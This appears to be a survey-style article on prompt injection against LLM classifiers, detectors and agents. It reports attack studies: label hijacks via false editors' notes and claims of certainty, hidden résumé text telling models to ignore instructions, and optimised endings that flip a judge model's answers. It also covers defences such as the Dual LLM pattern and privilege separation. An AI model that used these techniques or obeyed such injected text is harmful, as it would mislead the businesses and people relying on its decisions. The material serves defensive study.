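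Larger models were not reliably harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. But on spam, it succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on a task that compared the lengths of two words. Among the Qwen2.5 models, larger size seemed to help on two of four tasks. The researchers varied the strength of the attack from task to task, so these rates can be compared within a task but not between tasks.

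Adversarial training helped much more than model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current version of the classifier, added 200 successful or attempted attacks to a pool, and trained it on a mixture of attacked and ordinary examples. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%. On the spam task, further rounds brought it below 5% for models of all sizes. Accuracy on ordinary inputs usually stayed the same or improved.

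The resistance extended to a second attack, BEAST, which adds 25 tokens and does not use the classifier's weights. The attacks used in training always came at the end of the input, and the resistance extended less well to other positions. When the researchers inserted the tokens nine-tenths of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones lost more. No model resisted reliably when the tokens came at the start, the position where SecAlign was also weakest.

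Howe and colleagues then compared how much compute attackers and defenders need. For a model of a given size, when the developer doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could maintain a 2% success rate with less than twice as much compute as before. Larger models take more compute to attack, and the researchers think defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues beyond the sizes tested.

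These attacks used strings of optimised tokens, and the strongest needs the classifier's weights. A customer writing to the email sorter can't see the weights or the scores, so the rates don't estimate how often a plain sentence asking for "refund" would work. They do show that a model with no written instruction and no text output can still be easy to fool. Both model families are now old, and no later study seems to cover a similar range of sizes.

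### Heads that look for injections

In the email sorter, the head makes the program's decision. Developers also use heads to screen text before it reaches another model, with labels such as "injection" and "harmless". If such a detector misses an attack, the second model may still resist it. A false alarm blocks a customer's harmless email. The detector can output only its labels, but this doesn't limit what the second model can write.

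Meta's Prompt Guard is a widely tested detector of this kind. Meta built the first version by fine-tuning mDeBERTa, a small multilingual model (*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, 2024). The paper warns that attackers can adapt to the detector because anyone can download it, and reports that fine-tuning it on an application's own data gives the best results.

Wang, Zhang and Gu (2025) tried such fine-tuning on the later Prompt Guard 2, which has 86 million weights, and describe the result in an appendix to *PromptSleuth*. As released, the detector raised no false alarms on their dataset but missed 59% of the attacks. After fine-tuning on the same dataset, it made no mistakes. When the researchers changed the content of the attacks but kept the structure of the task, the fine-tuned detector missed 85 of 100. A detector can therefore score perfectly on familiar attacks and still miss most altered ones. The test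 doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the detector worse at these, because the researchers did not report how the released version did on them.

Other detectors have had the same difficulty. An early version of the *GuardNet* (2026) detector did well on data like its training examples, but its F1 score was only 0.46 on a dataset it had not seen. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) tested three released detectors, including Prompt Guard 2, on injections that take effect only after a later event. With thresholds that allowed false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs, the detectors caught at most 52.7% of these injections.

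Detectors that train only a head on a frozen model have given mixed results. Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, collected about 467,000 harmless and malicious prompts and converted each into a vector with one of three existing models. They then trained several classifiers on the vectors, including logistic regression, which has the same form as a simple head. They measured how often a classifier would score a random malicious prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. Logistic regression reached 61% to 64%, and random forest, a more flexible method, reached 73% to 76%. A single layer on a frozen model may therefore be too simple to tell malicious prompts from harmless ones, even when the vector contains some of the relevant information.

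Crawford and McClure (2026) used a larger head, with three hidden layers, on a frozen Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights. Their paper, *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks*, studies agents that analyse unknown programs, where an attacker can hide an injection in the program's text. The detector classified 97.6% of its test texts correctly, but the published scores are consistent with a test set of only 41 texts, five of them attacks. The researchers then searched automatically for injections that would pass the detector and still divert the agent. They found one for 13 of 20 programs, even when the detector examined the same output that the agent would read.

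False alarms are the other weakness. Li and Liu (2024) measured them in *InjecGuard* with a dataset of 339 harmless samples called NotInject. They built it by listing words, such as "ignore", that are much more common in known injections than in ordinary requests. A language model and three people checked the list, and a model then wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the words each. The four openly available detectors they tested, including the first Prompt Guard, accepted fewer than 60% of the samples.

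Li and Liu reduced the problem by feeding their own detector every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token cannot be an attack, so any token the detector flagged was a word it had wrongly learned to associate with attacks. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences from these words and added them to the training data. The resulting detector averaged over 83% accuracy across attacks, ordinary inputs and NotInject. A developer who trains a detector for the email sorter would need similar examples, because attackers and customers who are owed a refund would both often use the word "refund".

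## Can an attacker still choose the label?

The email sorter can still answer "refund" when its output is restricted by a fixed list, a logit bias or a classification head. In a label hijack, injected text makes the model choose the label the attacker wants. Hamiel (2023) gave an early example in *Reducing The Impact of Prompt Injection Attacks Through Design*. His program had to answer "True" if a text contained the word "attack" and "False" if it didn't, and an injected instruction made it answer "False" when the correct answer was "True".

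### Five systems and 200 news articles

In November 2026, Yao and colleagues measured how often hijacks succeed on current systems. The systems had to sort 200 articles from AG News, a public dataset, into world news, sport, business, or science and technology. For each article, the researchers randomly chose one of the three wrong topics as the attacker's target. They wrote five kinds of injected text, including a command to ignore earlier instructions, a false note from the editors and an imitation data label. They placed each text before the article, after it or in a separate field for notes, which made 15 attacked versions of every article.

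GPT-6 Luna returned label probabilities through an OpenAI interface built for such decisions, and Bosun is a small open model built for the same purpose. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Flash, both general language models, answered with an option letter. The fifth system was a ready-made classifier not trained for this task. An attack counted as a hijack only if the model chose the target topic for the attacked article and a different one for the clean article.

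| System | Correct on clean articles | Hijacked |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 89% | 18% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 24% |
| Ready-made classifier | 90% | 30% |
| Bosun | 78% | 54% |

Accuracy on clean articles predicted resistance poorly, since injections hijacked the most accurate system twice as often as Kimi K3. The rates are averages over all 15 versions, so a well-chosen injection can succeed much more often. However, no prompt told the models to disregard instructions in the article, so a developer who adds such a warning to label restriction may see fewer hijacks.

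The false editors' note claimed that the editors had already assigned the article to the target topic. In a later test, it succeeded more often on four of the five systems than a command to ignore all instructions and answer with complete certainty. Every attacked example in StruQ's and SecAlign's training contains a command, so those examples don't directly teach a model to resist a note like this, which has none.

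### An alarm for low confidence

The program can't detect which label an attacker wants, but it can often read the probability the model assigns to its answer. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, GPT-6 Luna labelled a clean sports article as sport with 100% probability. With the false note added, it chose world news with 80% probability. A program could therefore send any answer with a low probability to a member of staff.

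To test this idea, the researchers first checked whether hijacked answers tend to be less confident than clean ones. They used a measure called AUROC. If S is 1 minus the probability of the chosen label, then

AUROC = P(S_hijacked > S_clean) + ½ P(S_hijacked = S_clean)

for a randomly drawn hijacked answer and a randomly drawn clean answer to the same set of articles. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every hijacked answer is less confident than every clean one. Four systems scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Bosun scored 0.55, which is close to guessing.

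The researchers then built the alarm and set its threshold so that at most 5% of 100 separate clean articles would trigger it. They tested it on 200 new articles that ended with the false note. They also tested a version of the note with an added sentence claiming that the label was certain and asking for full probability. The table shows the results for the three systems they accessed through a provider's service.

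| System | False note: hijacked / missed by the alarm | With a claim of certainty: hijacked / missed by the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 60% / 67% | 99% / 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 27% / 51% | 100% / 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 21% / 70% | 100% / 100% |

The figures for the plain note are rough. Margins of error for single systems span 21% to 100%, and over four similar runs the alarm missed between 42% and 76% of these hijacks. The alarm's failure against claims of certainty is much clearer, with a miss rate of 92% or more in both runs that tested it. The added sentence also made hijacks far more frequent, and the researchers wrote it without querying any of the models.

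An alarm can fail this badly even though low confidence ranks hijacks well. Suppose the email sorter answers 100 clean emails with these invented probabilities:

| Number of clean emails | Probability of the chosen label |
|---|---|
| 80 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 5 | 75% |
| 5 | 60% |

Suppose also that the model labels every hijacked email "refund" with 80% confidence. It is more confident than that in 90 of the 100 clean answers, so the AUROC is 0.90. But if the alarm may go off for at most five clean emails, its threshold has to be below 75%, and every hijack passes. To catch the hijacks, the developer would have to raise the threshold above 80% and accept false alarms on 10% of clean emails. If the attacker claims certainty and the model's confidence on hijacked emails rises to 98%, the AUROC falls only to 0.80, but catching them now means false alarms on 20% of clean emails.

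The real systems behaved similarly. Most clean answers were nearly certain, but a few ambiguous articles lowered the threshold to a top probability of 62% to 70%. When the attack included the claim of certainty, the typical hijack had a probability of 96% to 99%. On Bosun, an automated search for a better attack text found hijacks with higher probabilities than the clean answers, so the alarm would have flagged genuine articles before the hijacks.

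Getting a second answer didn't help either. When the injected text claimed certainty, a second model chose the attacker's topic in at least 99% of the hijacks, and so did the same model when the researchers reworded the question and shuffled the options. Low confidence was also a weaker sign of a hijack on a harder task, sorting questions from Yahoo Answers into four similar categories. On that task, it separated hijacked questions from clean ones clearly better than chance on only two of the five systems, because the models often had low confidence on clean questions too.

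### A model that resists familiar injections

Some systems resist the usual attacks much better. Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe, receives the developer's question and the material to judge in separate fields and returns only probabilities for the allowed answers. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) adapted 510 cases from InjecAgent so that Jev had to choose an agent's next action from three options. The injected instruction switched Jev to the attacker's option in nine cases (1.8%). Adding a command to ignore all previous instructions reduced this to zero.

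Wu and Lim then gave an automated search access to Jev's probabilities and let it try 24 more texts per case, which raised the success rate to 3.5%. The successes were concentrated in cases where no label had a clear lead beforehand or where the attacker had written most of the material. The search could only combine a small set of ready-made phrases, so it was a fairly weak adaptive attack.

*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) first confirmed that common injections don't work on Jev, as none changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests on emails. The paper then tried a stronger search, which gave a very different result. The search adds a few words to the end of a document, edits them at random and keeps the edits that raise the probability of the wrong answer. It is not allowed to use words that name the subject of the question, so the correct answer stays the same. A search of 2,000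 queries took about two minutes and cost around ten cents.

On nine public datasets, this search changed 58 of 180 confident and correct answers. Liu and colleagues also looked for one ending per dataset that worked on many documents. Endings found using ten documents changed the answers for 114 of 264 other documents (43%), while a neutral note changed none. One ending, found with a question about computer science papers, changed 90% to 100% of the answers on five other datasets with different questions.

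The sender of an email can't see the sorter's probabilities, but this matters less if the attack transfers between tasks. Someone who knows which commercial model a company uses could run the search on their own account and then send the finished text once. None of the endings was a command. For the five with the most common form, telling Jev to treat the content as untrusted made no difference.

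Most of Jev's questions in these tests had only two possible answers, so any change to the answer gave the attacker the intended result. Moving an email to one particular label out of four may be harder.

### Hidden text in résumés

Job applicants already try to influence labels. In *Understanding and Defending Against Resume-Based Prompt Injections in HR AI* (September 2025), Akdemir and Levy describe injections they found in real résumés on Indeed, the job site where they work. The applicants hid the text from human readers by using a tiny white font. Most of the messages told the model to ignore its instructions and call the candidate excellent.

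Indeed's program gives a résumé a label from 0 to 4 for each of an employer's criteria, where 0 means that the résumé contains no evidence for that criterion. The answer has to follow a fixed schema, so an injection can only change which label the model picks. Akdemir and Levy tested ten injections on five OpenAI models, with 12 ways of arranging the prompt and two response formats, making 1,200 experiments. Each experiment used the same 50 job-applicant pairs, which had 485 criteria in total. An attack counted as successful if it caused a statistically significant drop in the share of 0 labels.

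| Model | Successful attacks, average over all prompts | With the weakest prompt | With the strongest prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.8% | 10% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.6% | 40% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 20.8% | 60% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48.7% | 90% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 52.1% | 100% | 0% |

When the prompt had no warning and no marks around the résumé, about half of the attacks succeeded across the five models. The best prompt cut this to 4% by putting the résumé between tags in its own message, with a warning directly before and after it that the candidate was trying to manipulate the evaluation. The program gave this warning for every résumé, including honest ones. Akdemir and Levy did not check whether the warning made the labels less accurate, and noted only that o4-mini sometimes refused to answer.

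The 0% results are weaker than they look. The researchers corrected their significance test for the number of comparisons. If they corrected for all 1,200 of them, an attack counted as a success only if it cut the share of 0 labels from about 34% to about 23% or less. An injection that improved the labels of only a few applicants would have counted as a failure, even though it worked for those applicants. The attacks were also static, and the models are now old.

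Programs that grade answers or review papers have a similar weakness, because the person they assess writes most of what the model reads. In their review of earlier work, Liu and colleagues list short texts that raise a judge model's scores and optimised injections that make it choose the attacker's answer. In another case, adding just a colon made Jev accept wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues also had Jev judge whether records of an agent's actions were safe. They searched for a short note to insert into one tool's output. On one dataset, a note falsely claiming that a reviewer had found the record safe turned 9 of 30 correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe". On another, the best note changed 1 of 30.

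### Are trained models harder to hijack?

None of these studies tested StruQ, SecAlign or their successors, and the published tests of those methods provide little evidence about labels. The main tests of StruQ and SecAlign used commands to print a fixed word, and the email sorter's list would block that word anyway.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) comes closer. It retested the released StruQ and SecAlign versions of Llama 3 on two collections that are more varied, OpenPromptInjection and MMLU-PI, and found both defences less effective than their developers had reported. Five of the seven tasks in OpenPromptInjection are classification tasks, such as spam detection. But *A Sentence Relation-Based Approach to Sanitizing Malicious Instructions* (2026) explains that an attack on this collection succeeds when the model performs a different task, for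 example by judging the sentiment of a message it should have checked for spam. A label list for spam detection would exclude the answers to that other task too.

Results on choosing between tools may not carry over to labels either. *Heads of Security* (2026) reran SecAlign on InjecAgent and found that 90% to 95% of the model's outputs were invalid. In one setting with 100 cases, the model chose the attacker's tool once, chose another valid action four times and produced invalid output 95 times. The attack success rate is 1% if the invalid outputs count as failed attacks and 20% if they are excluded. Constrained decoding would have forced a valid choice in those 95 cases, but the test doesn't show what the model would have chosen.

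It is hard to find a published figure for how often an injection makes a StruQ or SecAlign model switch from one valid label to another. A developer who wants to rely on such a model can measure this rate by adding injections that ask for "refund" to a few hundred emails whose correct labels are known.

### False claims and slanted arguments

Suppose Dana's parcel arrived on Monday, but on Tuesday she writes that it never came and asks for her money back. "Refund" is the right label for this email, so a model that chooses it has done what the developer asked, but the company still loses $50.

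Wang, Chi and Jiang (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Decision*, offer a way to describe the difference. They treat the correct decision as

D* = R(F)

where R is the rule in the developer's question and F is the set of facts. An injected instruction tries to make the model answer something other than R(F). A false claim changes what the model takes F to be, and the model can then apply the rule perfectly and still cause a loss. Training can't prevent this, because a model that ignored what customers say about their parcels would be useless for sorting their emails. A label list can't prevent it either, since the answer is on the list. The company has to check the claim against its delivery records before it pays.

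The distinction also affects how to read attack success rates. JevOut, an earlier attack on Jev, inserts natural-sounding sentences into the material. When Wang and colleagues ran it, it changed 125 of 221 correct answers. In 99 of those cases, the inserted sentences added new factual claims. If the claims had been true, the new answer might have been right, so these cases don't show that the model reasoned badly.

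Wang and colleagues therefore built an attack that isn't allowed to add facts, give commands or claim authority. One language model writes comments supporting a wrong answer, for example by proposing a looser reading of the question. A second model, which isn't given the correct answer, rejects any comment that breaks the rules. The attack then uses Jev's probabilities to choose which comments to build on. Every comment is marked as external when it reaches Jev.

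These comments changed 75 of Jev's 216 correct answers (34.7%), and 65 of the 75 also passed a stricter check by another model. Five other decision models were more vulnerable, with rates between 47% and 67%. By the stricter check, the attack worked on 60% of questions that require an overall judgement of a long story, but on only 18% of yes-or-no questions about a passage. A refund rule with precise conditions should therefore leave less room for argument than a request to decide what seems fair.

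When the researchers replayed the successful comments against Jev, warnings, markers and a repeated question blocked between 41% and 57% of them. A low-confidence alarm blocked 64%, but it also sent about a quarter of Jev's correct answers on clean material to a person. When the attack was adapted to each defence, its successes fell by only 24% to 38%.

One defence blocked all 75. The program removes the outsiders' comments, asks the model again and uses the second answer. If s is the trusted material and u is the outsiders' text, the program's decision is

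F(s, u) = M(s) for every u

where M is the model's answer. Nothing in u can affect the decision, however persuasive it is, as long as the program knows who wrote each part and the model gives the same answer to the same input. The model can still be wrong about s, and the program also loses any comment that points out a real mistake.

The email sorter can't use this defence, because the whole email comes from an outsider and nothing would be left to sort. The company could use it one step later, after the sorter labels an email "refund", by making a second decision based only on the order, the payment and the courier's records. Dana's email would then trigger that decision but could not influence its result.

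## Do label-only outputs protect the rest of the program?

So far, ordinary code has acted on the email sorter's label. Suppose the company adds an assistant, a second language model that can look up orders, write to customers and pay refunds of any size. Giving the assistant Dana's altered email would expose a model with all these tools to the attacker's sentence. The company can avoid this by giving the assistant only the sorter's label. The sorter is then a quarantined model, which reads untrusted data but has no tools and may return only restricted values.

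### Willison's two models

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed splitting an assistant between two language models. A privileged model takes the user's requests and can use tools. A quarantined model processes untrusted text, and the developer should expect an attacker to take it over at any moment. Ordinary software, called the controller, runs the tools and passes material between the models.

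A summary of an email can repeat an injection from the email, so the privileged model must not read free text from the quarantined model. The controller therefore stores the text under a name, called an opaque variable, and gives the privileged model only the name. For example, when a user asks for a summary of their latest email, the controller fetches the email and stores it as VAR1. The privileged model outputs an instruction to summarize VAR1. The quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as VAR2. The privileged model then outputs an instruction to show VAR2 to the user.

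Opaque variables work when the next step is the same whatever the text contains. They fail if the user wants a calendar event only when one of three emails requests a meeting, because the privileged model's next step then depends on what the emails say. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) call such tasks data-dependent. By their count, these make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its workplace chat tasks. Wang and colleagues judged that 34 of the 41 defences they surveyed could not handle tasks whose next step depends on what the agent reads.

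Willison's original design made one exception, for a quarantined model that sorts text into a fixed set of categories. The controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it on. He still called his design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text through removes the protection. A user can also fall for a trick in a hijacked summary, such as a request to paste private data into a website.

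### Numbers and choices instead of text

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) turned Willison's exception into a general method. The quarantined model may pass on integers, floating-point numbers (numbers with a fractional part), booleans (true or false) and choices from a list the developer has written and checked. It may combine several of these in one record, called a handoff, and constrained decoding enforces the format. The model can pass on free text only in an opaque variable.

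The benefit is easiest to see with a short list. Let u be the untrusted text, Q(u) the handoff that the quarantined model makes from it, and r the user's request. The privileged model P then takes the action

a = P(r, Q(u))

If the set H of permitted handoffs has |H| members, the text u can produce at most |H| different actions for a given request, assuming that P always gives the same answer to the same input. The sorter has four labels, so the developer can run the assistant once with each label and see everything an email could make it do with a given request and order record. This check soon becomes impossible as handoffs grow.

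### Shopping, scheduling and fixing bugs

Jacob and colleagues built three agents that have to make decisions based on untrusted data, each with and without the defence.

The shopping agent looks for a product that fits a user's request on WebShop, a simulated store with about 1.2 million products. Its quarantined model reads each customer review and returns two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model sees the median of each score and the number of reviews. The attack was a sentence in one review telling the agent to leave the page.

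The calendar agent arranges meetings by email. Its quarantined model turns the other person's messages into a list of suggested times, each chosen from fixed slots, and stores the meeting's description in an opaque variable. The attacker asked for the contents of the user's calendar.

The bug-fixing agent needs a more complex handoff. The quarantined model studies a bug report and a copy of the code, then returns one of 52 bug categories, one of three difficulty levels and a list of places in the code. Each place consists of a file number, the first and last line, and one of eight roles, such as "suspected to contain the bug". A planning model that never sees the report uses this output to write three repair plans. A quarantined judge, which has seen the report, returns only the number of the best plan. The privileged model then repairs a clean copy of the code. The attacker had added a request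 for an unrelated file to the report.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed: undefended / defended | Attack success: undefended / defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% / 22.4% | 31.7% / 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90% / 91% | 63% / 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% / 45.0% | 98.9% / 0% |

On the 180 bugs, the defended agent fixed 81 and the undefended one fixed 123. Jacob and colleagues attribute the loss to details that real bug reports explain in ordinary language. They also had to test handoff formats on a separate set of 52 bugs before choosing this one.

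The shopping result is weaker evidence of how much the defence reduces performance. WebShop has no reviews, so the researchers had GPT-4o write some. A purchase counted as successful if the product had the attributes and price the user wanted, so an agent could probably do well without learning much from the reviews.

The attack success rates come from one fixed text per agent, written to attack the undefended version. The shopping attack told the agent to click the back button, which the quarantined model cannot do. An attacker who knew the design would ask for a score of 0 instead, but the researchers did not test this. The main support for the defence is therefore the argument that no free text reaches the privileged model. The 0% results are consistent with that argument but add little support for it.

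That argument also has to hold for later requests. When the calendar agent books a meeting, it copies the description from the opaque variable into the user's calendar, which the privileged model can read. Unless the program hides descriptions written by outsiders, an injection could reach the privileged model the next time the user schedules a meeting. For this reason, *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) suggests withholding event descriptions from a booking assistant.

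### Can a number contain an instruction?

Jacob and colleagues argue that integers cannot represent an instruction, because an instruction needs some free text. Iskhakov (2025) likewise writes in *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern*, "Numbers can't contain instructions!" His company sells a version in which the main model sends multiple-choice questions about the untrusted text and receives only the number of each answer.

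Taken literally, the claim is false, because computers store all text as numbers. In the usual encoding, each letter of plain English takes one byte, or 8 bits, and the word "refund" is the integer 125,779,836,235,364. The useful question is how much a handoff can hold. One choice from N options carries at most log₂ N bits, and n such choices carry

C = n × log₂ N

The figure for the bug-fixing agent assumes 4,096 files with up to 1,024 lines each.

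| What the quarantined model returns | Capacity |
|---|---|
| One boolean | 1 bit |
| One of the sorter's four labels | 2 bits |
| Two review scores from 0 to 10 | 6.9 bits |
| One 64-bit integer | 64 bits, or 8 characters |
| 100 of the sorter's labels | 200 bits, or 25 characters |
| Ten places in the code | 350 bits, or about 44 characters |

A single label is too small to carry a command, but 100 labels together can carry a short one. Jacob and colleagues define an integer as any whole number, so an integer can carry an unlimited amount of information. A developer should therefore set a range for every number, as the researchers did for the review scores.

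Encoded text is harmless until something decodes it. If the assistant receives 125,779,836,235,364 as an order number, nothing prompts it to turn the number into letters, and the order lookup will fail. A long list of integers between 97 and 122 is riskier, because these are the standard codes for the lower-case letters. Such codes appear in a language model's training text, so the model might recognise the word they spell. Jacob and colleagues limit arrays (lists of values) to a "small upper bound" to prevent what they call decoding attacks, but they don't specify the bound or report any test of such an attack. In two of their designs the quarantined model sets the length of the list, so code outside the model has to enforce the limit.

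Ordinary code can also do the decoding. In the bug-fixing agent, code replaces each file number with the file's path before passing it to the privileged model. This is safe if only trusted people can name files. If an outsider could add a file whose name was a command, that file's number would be enough to deliver the command to the privileged model.

FIDES, a system by Costa and colleagues, uses capacity in its security rule. It labels each piece of data as trusted or untrusted and records its type, ranking types by capacity from booleans to fixed lists to text. A developer can then let the agent act on an untrusted boolean, which limits the attacker's influence to 1 bit, while forbidding it to act on untrusted text. In the meeting example, the privileged model uses the boolean to decide whether to create an event, and the details go into the calendar through an opaque variable.

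An injection in quarantine can still influence decisions, because the main model bases them on answers from a model that has read the injection. Even a one-bit answer can change a decision, contrary to Iskhakov's claim that an injection in quarantine is "unable to influence any decisions".

### Wrong values in the right format

Jacob and colleagues place misleading inputs outside their threat model, and they acknowledge that an attacker could persuade the quarantined model to return irrelevant information. They therefore haven't shown that the shopping agent buys a good product or that the bug-fixing agent edits the right lines. A deliberately misleading bug report could falsely identify the code that checks passwords as faulty. The agent might then change correct code without receiving an instruction from the attacker.

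The median gives the shopping agent some protection. Suppose five honest reviews of a poor product have support scores of 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4, and the agent buys when the median is at least 7. One malicious review with a score of 10 raises the median only from 3 to 3.5. Five such reviews raise it to 7, and the agent buys the product. If the product had no honest reviews, one malicious review would be enough.

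Attacks of this kind are a known problem for agents that operate a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) describes a planner that writes all the steps in advance, including alternatives for different situations, and never sees the screen. An attacker can't add a step, but can alter what appears on the screen so that the agent takes a harmful alternative already in the plan. The paper calls this branch steering.

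*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) reports that the separation alone helps little. Across 74 cases, attacks succeeded 94.4% of the time against an ordinary agent and 89.5% against one with a separate planner and quarantined model. The benchmark contains cases designed to exploit such weaknesses, so these rates don't apply to everyday tasks. The agents also differed in more than structure, since GPT-5 did the planning in the second, while a small model with 7 billion weights did everything in the first.

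Wang and colleagues found a similar gap in defences that don't separate the models. They tested eight such defences on GPT-4o-mini. Several reliably blocked calls to unauthorised tools, but none reliably stopped attacks that used a false fact, such as an invented weather report, to make the agent follow the wrong branch of the user's own instructions. The user had allowed the resulting action, so a check on permitted actions would not block it.

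### What other designs allow

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare six ways to limit an agent, each of which makes it more secure but prevents it from doing some tasks. The table compares five of them with the method of Jacob and colleagues. It covers cases where the user's own request is trustworthy and the injection comes from other data.

| Design | What an injection cannot do | What it can still do | Tasks it permits |
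|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Reach the model, which never sees the results of its actions | Mislead a person who reads the results | Requests that match a fixed list of actions |
| Plan, then execute | Add an action to the plan | Change the content of an action, such as the text of an email | Tasks with steps that are clear from the request |
| Map-reduce | Affect the assessment of other documents | Falsify the result for its own document | Sorting or rating many documents |
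| Dual LLM | Reach the model that holds the tools | Change the text in opaque variables | Tasks that need the same steps whatever the text contains |
| Type-directed privilege separation | Reach the model that holds the tools as free text | Choose any permitted values | Decisions that a few numbers or choices can support |
| Code, then execute (CaMeL) | Change the program | Falsify data that the program uses | Tasks that a program written in advance can express |

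In the map-reduce design, a separate quarantined model assesses each document. Instructions hidden in a job applicant's CV could then raise that applicant's rating but not lower anyone else's. The sixth design removes the user's message before the model writes its reply. A car dealer's chatbot could turn a customer's message into a database search, delete the message and answer from the search results alone. A demand for a discount in the message would then not affect the answer.

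The email sorter resembles an action selector, but an action selector normally takes its request from a trusted user, while the sorter's choice of action depends on an email from a stranger.

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, addresses a flaw in the Dual LLM pattern. If a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting, the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. An injection in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model receives only the variable's name, so it can't detect the change. Willison explains that CaMeL turns the request into a program in a Python-like language and checks at each step that the data goes only to the right places. A rule about who may receive the document could then stop the program from sending it to the attacker.

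Such a check works only if its rules are right. *SPA* (2026) points out that when developers write detailed policies for each tool, the guarantee holds only if every policy is correct and complete. Rules are also hard to write for computer-use agents, because a click might close a window or confirm a payment, depending on what is on the screen.

Costa and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure how strict rules affect an agent's performance on AgentDojo. A static attack succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent and never against FIDES with its rules switched on. Without any attack, FIDES completed fewer tasks than the ordinary agent: 59% instead of 75% for office tasks, 41% instead of 70% for travel, 53% instead of 99% for banking and 48% instead of 93% for chat. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, an early reasoning model, raised FIDES's travel score from 41% to 68%, so part of the loss came from GPT-4o's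 difficulty in handling variables. The researchers left constrained decoding out of this evaluation, so it doesn't test their idea of letting booleans through.

The company's assistant could work from one label and one order number. The number must fall within a set range, and ordinary code should check that the order belongs to the customer who sent the email, because an injection could supply someone else's order number. The customer's explanation can go to a member of staff in an opaque variable that the assistant never reads.
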